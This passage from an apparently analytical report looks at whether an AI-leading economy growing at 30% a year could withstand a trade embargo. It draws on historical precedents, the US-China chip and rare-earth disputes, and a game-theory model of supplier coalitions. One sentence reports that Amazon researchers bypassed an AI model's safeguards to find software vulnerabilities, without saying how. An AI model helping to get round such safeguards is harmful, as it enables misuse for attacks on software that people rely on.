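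These comparisons concern individual plants, so they do not show that China as a whole did well in isolation. The country suffered a catastrophic famine between 1959 and 1961, after Mao's Great Leap Forward. Giorcelli and Li also cite research by Heblich and colleagues, which found that counties with the 156 Projects became too specialised and, as a result, did worse in the long run than similar counties without them.

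An AI leader could face the same problem as the machines-only plants. If an embargo removed the Dutch specialists who help maintain America's lithography machines, the machines would keep working for a while, but the chip plants might be unable to improve or replace them. AI could perhaps take over the role of the Soviet trainers, but it would first need their practical knowledge.

Six years of benefit from imported machines is also a long time for an economy growing at 30% a year, which would be nearly five times as large by the end. But it would need far more equipment to produce that much than it had when trade stopped, so the six years help only if it can get more machines.

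### Britain's growing dependence on trade

The Soviet Union and China were copying richer countries. Britain during the Industrial Revolution is the closest precedent for a leading country that outgrows the rest, because British inventors developed much of the new technology themselves. Historians have long argued over whether trade mattered to Britain's growth. The economists Robert Thomas and Deirdre McCloskey wrote that trade "was the child of industry", and by one estimate self-sufficiency in 1860 would have cost Britain only about 6% of its national income.

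Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2014) reached a much higher figure in *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution*. Their model divides the world into Britain, North America (with the Caribbean) and everywhere else, and each region produces up to eight kinds of goods. They fitted it to trade in the 1760s and again in the 1850s. To simulate isolation, they shrank the land, labour and capital of Britain's trading partners by 95% and calculated how far British living standards would fall.

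| Trade that Britain loses | Loss in the 1760s | Loss in the 1850s |
|---|---|---|
| With North America | Under 2% | 1.6 to 3.6% |
| With the rest of the world | 1.7% | Over 10% |
| With everyone | Just over 3% | Over 27% |

In the 1760s, isolation would have made England's cotton industry larger, because England still imported cotton cloth from India. By the 1850s, British mills sold about 60% of their output abroad, and isolation would have cut output by almost three-fifths. With no trade at all, the industry would have disappeared, since Britain grew no cotton. The model does not go as far as ending all trade, because a good that nobody can supply would have an infinite price.

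The table also shows why a partial embargo does much less damage than a total one. If Britain had lost its trade with North America in the 1850s, the damage would have been a few percent, because it could have bought more cotton from India, Egypt and Brazil. Losing all its trade would have done about twice the combined damage of losing North America alone and losing everyone else alone.

#### Why a growing leader needed more imports

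Clark and colleagues then asked what had made Britain more dependent on trade. They started with the economy of the 1760s and changed its technology, workers and capital to those of the 1850s, one at a time.

If productivity had grown equally fast in every industry, the loss from isolation would have stayed at about 3%. But it grew much faster in cotton and iron than in farming, and this uneven progress alone raises the loss to 9.4%. Britain had become far better than other countries at making some things, so it would have lost more by having to make everything itself. Growth in the workforce and capital, with no change in technology, raises the loss to 18.3%. Britain had many more people on the same land, and it had to sell manufactured goods abroad to pay for their food. The two changes together raise the loss to about a third, close to the result for the actual economy of the 1850s.

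Over about ninety years, Britain's population nearly tripled and income per person rose by 45% in the model, so total income roughly quadrupled. An economy growing at 30% a year would quadruple in just over five years.

An AI leader could come to depend on imports in the same way, and much faster. Its digital workers and robots would multiply while its ore deposits and oil fields stayed the same. The robots would need copper, magnets and energy rather than wheat. Binder's estimates suggest that a country could turn to much poorer deposits at home and still grow explosively, an option Britain did not have with farmland.

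How much uneven progress would increase the leader's dependence on trade depends on what AI automates first. If AI transformed software and design long before factories, the leader would sell AI services and buy goods, much as Britain sold cloth and bought food. Davidson expects something like this and predicts that most manufacturing after AGI would happen abroad. If robots spread through every industry at once, the British calculation with equal productivity growth would be the better guide, and dependence would hardly rise for this reason.

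A loss of 27% would set back a leader growing at 30% by only about 14 months, if its growth rate did not change. Clark and colleagues do not estimate how isolation would have affected Britain's growth rate, because they take the new technology as given. Other historians think that trade encouraged the inventions themselves. Ronald Findlay and O'Rourke argue that, with less trade, expanding mills would have driven up the price of raw cotton and driven down the price of cloth, making innovation less profitable. McCloskey doubts that such effects were important, and Joel Mokyr concludes that ingenuity drove trade, not the reverse. An AI leader would have other reasons to innovate, including wanting to escape the embargo, but rising material prices and falling product prices would reduce its companies' profits too.

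### American growth behind tariffs

The United States overtook Britain economically while maintaining some of the highest tariffs in the industrial world. From the Civil War until 1913, the average tariff on goods subject to duty was mostly between 40 and 50%. The economy grew by about 4% a year between 1870 and 1913, faster than any large European economy.

The decades of American growth behind tariffs are good evidence that a large country can become the leading economy without free trade in goods. The United States had a continent-sized home market and its own coal, iron, copper, oil and farmland, so it depended far less on imports than Britain did. But the tariffs did not keep out people, money or ideas. More than 20 million immigrants arrived during those decades, British investors helped pay for the railways, and American firms freely used European chemistry and steelmaking. Much of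 the growth came from additional workers and capital, and foreigners supplied some of both.

AGI might supply domestic substitutes for immigrant labor and British savings. Robots could do the immigrants' work, and an economy that reinvested most of its output would not need foreign capital. The American case therefore makes an isolated AI leader look more plausible, provided that it has enough raw materials. It is weaker evidence that such a country could do without foreign equipment, because a tariff only makes foreign machines more expensive, and an American manufacturer who badly needed one could still pay the duty.

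### From catching up to leading

Most of the evidence that fast growth needs trade comes from countries that could copy technology already invented elsewhere, which can let a poor country grow by 7% or more a year. This advantage disappears once a country gets close to the technological frontier, and Japan and Korea slowed down even though they kept trading. Rich countries with open borders have mostly grown by 2 or 3% a year since the 1970s. An AI leader growing at 30% a year would therefore break with the historical record even under free trade, and the extra growth would have to come from automation.

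Automated research would replace much of the knowledge that fast-growing economies used to import, although a leader in AI might still lag in lithography or magnet making. Foreign customers seem easier to do without. The Soviet Union needed them mainly to pay for imported machines, because the state bought the steel and tractors its factories made. An economy that expanded by building more power stations, robots and chip plants would likewise buy most of its own output.

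The need for foreign equipment has been much more persistent. Every fast grower discussed here, even the most closed, imported advanced machines. The Soviet Union and China had already received many of theirs when the supply stopped. No country has built a modern industrial base quickly without foreign machines. AGI might make that possible, but no country in the growth records has tried it with abundant skilled labour.

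The growth records also contain no country that sustained growth of 30% a year by expanding its industry. Guyana's output grew by more than 30% in four of the five years from 2020 to 2024, but only because foreign companies had begun pumping oil off its coast and selling it abroad. Shenzhen, the Chinese city next to Hong Kong, is a closer example of explosive industrial growth. By official figures, it grew by more than 20% a year on average for four decades, and considerably faster at the start. Millions of workers came from the rest of China, while money, machines and orders came through Hong Kong. An isolated leader with AGI could make its own workers, but it would also have to supply its own machines.

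## The AI boom during the US–China trade conflict

The United States and China have been restricting trade with each other since 2018, and both have had an AI boom during that time. The conflict shows how AI development and investment fare when trade becomes harder, but it can't show whether explosive growth would survive an embargo, because neither country has grown explosively. The American boom is a poor test because the government exempted most of the equipment needed for AI from tariffs. China is a better test because it has had to build AI without reliable access to the best chips or the machines that make them.

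### From the first tariffs to the current truce

In July 2018, the United States put a 25% tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods, and China retaliated the same day. Over the next year and a half, the tariffs spread to about two-thirds of American imports from China, and the average rate on Chinese goods rose from 3% to about 19%. A partial agreement in January 2020 stopped the escalation but left most of the tariffs in place.

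Restrictions on chips began separately in 2019, when Washington limited American sales to Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and pressed the Dutch government not to let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In 2020 Washington barred foreign plants that used American equipment from making Huawei's chips. The controls of October 2022 covered all of China, banning sales of the most advanced AI chips and of much of the machinery for making them. Washington tightened these rules in 2023 and extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

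Tariffs peaked in April 2025, when new American duties on most Chinese goods reached 145% and Chinese duties on American goods reached 125%. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called this "the equivalent of an embargo". In May the two governments cut the rates to 30% and 10%. China had meanwhile restricted exports of rare earths, and it announced wider restrictions in October. On October 30, President Trump and President Xi agreed to a one-year truce that lowered the American rate by another ten percentage points and suspended the October restrictions.

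In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind most of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 stayed in force because they rest on a different law, and the government turned to other laws to replace some of the tariffs it had lost.

On November 9, 2026, a day before the truce was due to expire, China effectively extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). China is keeping a 10% additional tariff on American goods and will hold off on a further 24% until January 10, 2027, according to Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that the pause on rare earth export curbs was extended for the same period. In return, Washington continues to suspend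 measures against China's shipping industry and a rule that would extend export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, but the summit produced no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, currently ships no advanced ones to China, though Beijing is as responsible for this as Washington.

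The leading AI countries trade under a truce that lasts two months at a time, while a new chip plant takes years to build.

### What the American boom imports

Customs records don't show whether a transformer is for a data centre or a hospital. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, therefore had a language model sort more than 18,000 product codes by their relevance to AI infrastructure. It put 645 codes in the most relevant group, which includes computers and chips as well as refined copper, cooling equipment and electrical gear.

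American imports of these goods came to $379 billion in 2025, up 72.6% on 2023, as Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, reports. Imports of goods with little relevance to AI rose by only 2.5%. The two groups had followed nearly identical trends until 2024, and simpler ways of sorting the products gave similar results. The AI-related share of all imports rose from 15% to 23% over the same two years, according to a passage from Waugh's paper that the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes. (The share must rest on a wider definition than the dollar figure, since $379 billion is only about 11% of US goods imports.)

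Taiwan and Mexico each supply about a quarter of the AI-related goods. Mexico's share is large because it makes much of the electrical, cooling and networking equipment, and some parts probably cross the Mexican border several times before they reach a data centre. Mainland China supplies less than 10%, so if it alone stopped selling to the United States, the buildout would lose a small part of its imports by value, although that part might include a few essential goods.

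These goods mostly escaped the trade war. Waugh calculates that the effective tariff in 2025 was 4.5% on AI-related imports and 12.1% on other goods. Exemptions covered about 69% of the AI-related imports, and the Supreme Court ruling did little to change this. Lincicome, Carrillo Obregon and Smitson (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Being Fueled by Imports—and Free Trade*, trace the low rate largely to Trump's 2025 decision to exempt AI inputs from the global tariffs. They write for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, and ask how many other American industries might benefit from the same treatment.

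The boom therefore happened under a tariff exemption, so it does not show whether a country could grow this way under an embargo. Even without the exemption, it would have shown little. Taxing AI-related goods at 12.1% instead of 4.5% would have added about $29 billion to the 2025 import bill, roughly 3% of the $840 billion a year that companies now spend on data centres and the equipment inside them (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*).

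Some of the protection may be ending. A 15% tariff on polysilicon products, such as the wafers used to make chips, was due to take effect on December 4, 2026. American companies rushed to import equipment before that date, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026).

So far, AI has made the leading AI country import more, though advanced AI might eventually reduce its need for trade. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley calculates for the bank ING that US technology imports tripled in two years to $60 billion a month, while exports rose from $9 billion to $17 billion. In World Trade Organization simulations cited by Conversable Economist, AI raises world trade by 34 to 37% by 2040, but world output by only 12 to 13%. However, today's AI does not build its own hardware, so its need for imports is weak evidence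 about the needs of an AI that could.

### How much AI adds to American growth

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians usually calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the other terms include spending on foreign goods, which the country didn't produce. Many people misread the minus sign as showing that imports reduce output. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on foreign servers, investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $75 million. GDP rises by the remaining $25 million, which American builders and manufacturers produced.

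That split is close to the real one. Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, assumes that 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction come from abroad, or about 75% overall. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Using these figures in the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, Furman estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the rise in share prices that came with it.

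These are effects on the level of GDP. The next table gives contributions to its growth, in percentage points at an annual rate.

| Quarter | US growth | AI investment before subtracting imports | Imported equipment | AI investment after subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.2% | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | About 1.5 | About −1.5 | Close to zero |

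The contributions in the first two rows come from Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The three Federal Reserve economists add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts, scaled down because consumers buy some of them. The result is approximate because the investment figures include office computers and power lines that have nothing to do with AI, and leave out the networking equipment inside data centres.

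The last row combines two rougher sources. Analysts at the Russian firm Euler calculated for Kommersant that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 points from growth in the third quarter. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and AI-related imports almost cancelled out. The rush to beat the December tariff may have exaggerated this, because a server that is still in a warehouse counts as an import but not yet as investment in computers. (It counts as inventory, so GDP itself is unaffected.)

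Estimates of AI's contribution to growth over longer periods vary. For the year to the second quarter of 2026, Knightley attributes 44% of growth to technology investment before subtracting net imports and 36% afterwards. For 2025, the analyst Joseph Politano attributes only about 0.2 percentage points of the 2.2% growth to AI investment, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*. The estimates differ mainly in which spending they count as AI and how they handle imports.

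None of them comes close to explosive growth. At 4.3% a year, output doubles in more than 16 years, compared with 2.6 years at 30%. American growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), so the third quarter beat the average by little more than one percentage point. To reach 30%, growth would have to rise by almost 26 points, about seventeen times what AI investment added even before subtracting imports.

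The feedback loop behind explosive growth also hasn't started in earnest. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still appears small, and that the recent improvement in American productivity probably has older causes. Factory construction is also moving in the wrong direction for explosive growth, even as the United States builds many more data centres. Spending on new factories fell by 22% over the past year after adjusting for costs, according to Furman, and private investment other than data centres and their equipment has shrunk as a share of GDP.

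The accounts also don't show how much the boom depends on trade. If an embargo had stopped the imported equipment in the third quarter, the investment that used it would have disappeared too, and measured growth would have been about the same, apart from some construction work. But the country would have lost most of its new computing capacity. Nine-tenths of the computers by value would have been missing, and the rest probably contained foreign chips. A country could have respectable GDP figures in the first months of an embargo while losing the equipment its later growth depended on.

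Share prices would probably react faster than GDP. In Furman's simulation, if the data-centre boom and the rise in AI share prices both ended, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower in the year after. That is not a recession, though Furman cautions that the result comes from one model.

AI hardware has become scarce even with open trade. Carollo and colleagues report that prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs rose enough to affect headline inflation. If suppliers in Korea and Taiwan struggle to meet demand from an economy growing at 4%, they would fall behind very quickly if it grew at 30%.

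### China without the best chips

China comes closer to a case of AI development under an embargo, though it has kept obtaining foreign computing power, some of it legally. Whenever Washington tightened its export limits, Nvidia designed a weaker chip that complied. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for DeepSeek-R1, on about 2,000 of these chips, a type that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

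Smugglers brought better chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. PBS News reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he now believed smuggling was taking place.

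Chinese companies could also rent the chips without importing them. Megaspeed sells them computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). In mid-November, four years after banning the chips, the US issued a rule that requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users. The rule also requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the aim is to align the rules on remote access with those on physical shipments (BIS 2026).

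Even the Chinese chips were partly foreign at first. An intermediary got TSMC to make more than two million of the processors used in Huawei's Ascend AI chips before anyone noticed. Huawei combined them with Korean memory, some of which Chinese firms had stockpiled before the ban. The Ascend's early success is therefore weaker evidence of China's manufacturing ability than it seemed at the time.

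#### When China stopped wanting the chips

Both governments have recently restricted China's access to American chips. In January 2026, Washington began to consider applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, though not the company's newest, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Beijing then restricted the imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In August, it let in the first H200s, deciding case by case. Each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

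Several large internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, while around 600,000 are in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of these and related chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped, but did not explain why or for how long.

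This makes it harder to measure how much the American controls hurt China. Chinese companies are short of computing power, but they could get more immediately if their own government allowed it. Beijing is accepting slower growth in computing now to build a stronger chip industry later, even though trade is still partly open. Davidson imagined an AI leader withdrawing from trade in much the same way.

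#### Good models, few computers

Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. The research group Epoch AI found that they had lagged behind the best American models by about seven months on average since 2023. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American ones. The real gap is probably larger, because the leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

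The gap in computing is much wider. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work per unit of energy.

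Horinger is 7% as large as Colossus 2, a difference of about 14 times. Epoch AI has estimated that the performance of the leading AI clusters doubles roughly every nine months. At that pace, growing 14-fold takes almost three years, so Horinger is about as large as the largest American sites were around the end of 2023. This compares single sites, and a country could make up for smaller sites by building more of them. National totals are harder to find and older. In a 2025 survey of large AI clusters, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing performance and China about 15%. The survey covered only a fraction of existing clusters and did not count the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

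Chinese models lag American ones by several months, while Chinese hardware lags by perhaps three years, which suggests that Chinese developers make up for scarce chips in other ways. They write more efficient software and learn from published research, and American companies have accused them of training on the outputs of American models. A follower could continue most of this in isolation, but a leader couldn't, because it would have nobody ahead of it to learn from.

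Explosive growth depends on how many digital workers an economy can run, which model quality doesn't measure. If two countries had equally good AI but one had a tenth of the chips, that country would have about a tenth of the digital workforce. An embargo makes each additional digital worker more expensive even when it doesn't affect the quality of the AI. China's record under the controls suggests that an embargoed country could still invent better AI but would have trouble expanding its digital workforce.

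AI adds about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to China's annual growth in 2025–26, according to Yicai's *AI如何拉动中国经济？* (2026). This is within the range of the American estimates. But AI is still a small part of growth in both countries, so this similarity isn't good evidence that the controls are harmless.

#### Did the controls slow China or help it?

Chinese AI developers have been fairly clear that the export controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's. Restrictions on chipmaking machinery have probably done more lasting damage than those on chips. Without EUV machines, Chinese plants have to print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer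 and spoils more chips.

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia, argue that the controls gave Huawei a market. Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips and software, so before 2022 Chinese chip designers had few large customers to learn from. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% to zero. The argument resembles Juhász's account of French cotton spinning behind Napoleon's blockade.

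Huawei announced in 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips would use Huawei's own high-bandwidth memory. In December 2026, DeepSeek said these chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is progress, but running a finished model is easier than training a new one, because a training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks, while a user's request needs only a few chips for a moment.

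The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Huawei can take most of the Chinese market while China falls further behind in total computing power, if that market is much smaller than it would have been without US export bans. In 2022 the United States imposed bans on both chips and chipmaking machines. The chip ban created customers for Chinese designs, but the machine ban limited how many chips Chinese plants could make, so supply fell short of demand.

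It is also unclear how much of the substitution the controls caused. Beijing had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022 and would presumably have continued. The controls probably sped up substitution by persuading previously reluctant private companies that they could no longer count on American suppliers. After four years, China was producing usable chips, but not enough of them, and had no EUV machine in commercial use. During that time it still had access to older Dutch equipment, Japanese photoresists and foreign spare parts, much of which a full embargo would remove.

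### The rare-earth controls of 2025

This time China withheld a vital input, rare earths, from the country that was ahead in AI. On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced the largest of the new tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium, samarium and yttrium, and for magnets that contained them. The rules applied to buyers in every country.

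Companies could still export with a licence, but officials had few ready and demanded a lot of information about each buyer. Chinese magnet exports fell by about three-quarters in May compared with a year earlier. Shipments to the United States fell by more than 90%, to 46 tonnes.

The magnet shortage stopped car plants first. Ford shut its Chicago factory for a week in May, Suzuki suspended production of a small car in Japan, and European parts makers reported that several of their production lines had closed. These companies keep only a few weeks of parts in stock, so they felt the shortage within two months. No data centre is known to have stopped for lack of magnets. Hardware already installed kept running, and makers of disk drives and fans presumably had enough magnets to get through a short interruption.

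#### How fast Washington bargained

The first tariff cuts came on May 12, 38 days after the controls began. Rare earths were not the only reason, because tariffs of 145% were also hurting American importers and had frightened financial markets. Their role is clearer in the next round. When licences kept arriving slowly after the May agreement, Washington restricted exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. Both sides relented after meeting in London in June, and shipments of magnets to the United States rose to 353 tonnes that month. In July, Washington let Nvidia resume sales of a restricted AI chip, the H20, and the commerce secretary linked that decision to the agreement on magnets.

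Beijing's second attempt worked faster. On October 9 it announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Buyers who wanted the materials for advanced chips, or for AI with possible military uses, would need case-by-case approval. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Three weeks later the truce suspended the tariff and the controls, most of which had not yet taken effect. Washington also suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, which it had introduced a month earlier.

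The United States gave up technology restrictions within weeks to get cheap metals back, which in one case meant selling AI chips to its main rival. China bargained too, and in October it gave up controls that might have driven many customers away from its own exporters. But it is hard to conclude from this sequence that a lead in AI allowed the United States to ignore an embargo.

The shortage was far too small to slow the whole economy. American output grew at an annual rate of 4% in the second quarter of 2025, according to a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), although magnet imports had almost stopped midway through the quarter. Companies had rushed to import goods before the tariffs, and the drop in imports afterwards made growth look stronger than it was. This fits Nassar and colleagues' small estimates for the loss of a single mineral, and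 doesn't contradict the IEA's much larger figure, which is for a long and complete cutoff.

The US gave way long before the damage showed up in GDP. A government that sees car plants close in the second month of a shortage will consider what could happen by the sixth. No one knows whether an AI leader would hold out longer if it expected its economy to double every few years. It would have more to gain from waiting, but each month without parts would also do it more harm.

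#### What replaced the Chinese supply

Some goods still reached the United States despite Chinese restrictions. After China banned exports of antimony, gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico soared, though neither country mines much antimony. China's sales to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but it sold more to other countries and its total exports rose, so losing much of its largest national market was easier for China than losing access to one kind of machine.

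New production has taken longer. In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas separated dysprosium at its plant in Malaysia, which no company outside China was doing commercially at the time. In July the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine. The department also guaranteed the company a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for the main magnet metals, nearly twice the market price at the time, and promised that for ten years buyers would take everything a new magnet factory produced.

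Washington reached that deal about three months after the controls began, very fast for a government. The factory was due to open in 2028, three years later. That is reasonable for an ordinary economy, but one growing at 30% a year would be 2.2 times as large by then and would need far more magnets than the factory's designers had planned for. MP Materials also already had a working mine and a smaller magnet plant, and it could buy equipment abroad.

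The shortages continued even after the truce, which suspended the October controls but left the April licence requirements in place. The price of yttrium, which protects the inside of chipmaking machines and jet engines from heat and corrosion, rose more than tenfold outside China during 2025. In November 2026, nineteen months after the first controls, the United States was still suspending its own measures in exchange for another two months of supply.

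## Strategic analyses of an embargo against an AI leader

China's wider rare-earth controls of October 2025 lasted only three weeks because Washington could offer something in return. An embargo could last much longer if the countries behind it wanted to stop a leader's growth rather than just win a concession. There is less evidence on whether governments would start such an embargo and keep to it than there is on trade and growth, and much of it is reasoning about how governments might behave.

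### Why others might stop trading with a leader

Other countries might fear that the leader would dominate them. According to Forethought, a country that doubled its output relative to a rival's might gain the equivalent of 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that great powers would forcibly stop a rival from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. They expect cyberattacks on data centres and perhaps physical strikes on power and computing infrastructure, according to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. A government willing to go that far would presumably consider an embargo first, but embargoes work slowly, so a government that thought it had only months might skip it. Both the forecast and the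 inference about an embargo rest on judgement alone.

An embargo could also enforce a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement whose members would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI and control exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. These export controls are narrower than a general embargo, but they cover the goods that a leader would most need to expand its digital workforce.

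Retaliation is the most familiar motive for an embargo. China's rare-earth controls, for example, were partly retaliation for American tariffs. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) calls the United States an extreme example of a country that makes it harder for a rival to develop AI, and warns that such policies could reduce trust among nations.

The motive behind an embargo matters for growth because it affects how the embargo could end. A leader can end a retaliatory embargo by dropping its own restrictions. If the countries imposing the embargo fear domination, the leader might have to stop growing explosively or convince them that it would not use its strength against them.

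### Why a leader might cut itself off

An AI leader might itself restrict trade to stop others from copying its technology. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives three reasons why American companies and officials might limit foreign access to the best AI: rivals can train their own models on its outputs, criminals or hostile states can misuse it, and there may be too little computing power to serve everyone.

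Britain's bans on exporting machinery and skilled workers failed to prevent copying, as the French cotton mills showed. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that smugglers kept taking machines and blueprints abroad until the government gave up in the 1840s. An AI leader has an advantage that Britain lacked, because its companies can keep their models in their own data centres and sell only access, which they can switch off.

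In June 2026, the United States briefly barred foreign nationals from using two American AI models. Anthropic, an American company, had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check customers' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department let some American organisations resume using Mythos on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day.

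The record does not show that fear of copying led to the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter instead cited misuse, specifically the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", which could include copying (S&P Global, 2026).

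The episode therefore only loosely resembles a leader isolating itself to protect its technology. It lasted 18 days, and the United States kept importing chips throughout, so it doesn't test whether isolation slows growth. It is better evidence of how quickly a government can end trade in AI services and of the harm this does. American customers lost access to the models, as foreign customers did. The cutoff also weakened allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A press report on the website of Rep. Liccardo's office describes shaken trust around the world in the reliability of American AI. Customers who doubt that their supply will last have a reason to look for another supplier.

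The order also expanded what the US government might embargo. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, but it now treated remote access to an AI model as one, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm considers the department's authority to do this uncertain, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

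A leader that stops selling AI can still buy chips and metals, so this harms it much less than an embargo by its suppliers would. The harm is greater if those suppliers retaliate, or if the leader has little else to sell to pay for its imports.

### Whether the suppliers would hold together

Suppose ten countries make the same part and a fast-growing leader wants to buy it. A country that sells earns a profit of 3. But for every country that sells, each of the ten loses 1 in security and influence, because the sales help the leader dominate them. If all ten sell, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, compared with 0 if none sell.

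| Other countries that sell | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from selling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

A country gains 2 by selling, whatever the others do. So without an enforceable agreement, all ten countries sell, although all would be better off if none did.

The temptation increases as the leader grows. If its purchases rose by 30% a year, the profit from selling would go from 3 to 10 in about four and a half years. After that, all ten countries would be better off selling, even if they could enforce an embargo. (This holds the damage from the leader's growth constant. It would probably increase too.)

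The suppliers could punish any country that sells. Suppose each country still refusing to sell restricts its other trade with every seller, and each restriction takes a third of a point from the seller. The first country to sell would lose 3 points and gain only 2, so the embargo holds. But once four countries are selling, only five remain to punish the next one. It loses 1.7 points and still gains 2, so it sells, and the rest follow. An embargo might therefore hold for years and then collapse soon after a few defections. It would be weaker if punishing sellers also hurt the punishers, as it usually does.

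If the leader instead needs ten different parts, each made by only one country, a single refusal is enough to stop it. A country that expects the other nine to sell should refuse, because its payoff is then 0 instead of −7. Each country would most like another to refuse, so that it can keep its own sales and avoid the leader's anger. The numbers are invented, but the chip supply chain looks more like this second case, with Dutch lithography machines, German mirrors and Japanese photoresists.

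#### How the controls on China held

The closest real case is the coalition that restricts China's access to chipmaking equipment. *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations from 2022 to 2024 over ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These are less advanced than ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines but can still make fairly advanced chips.

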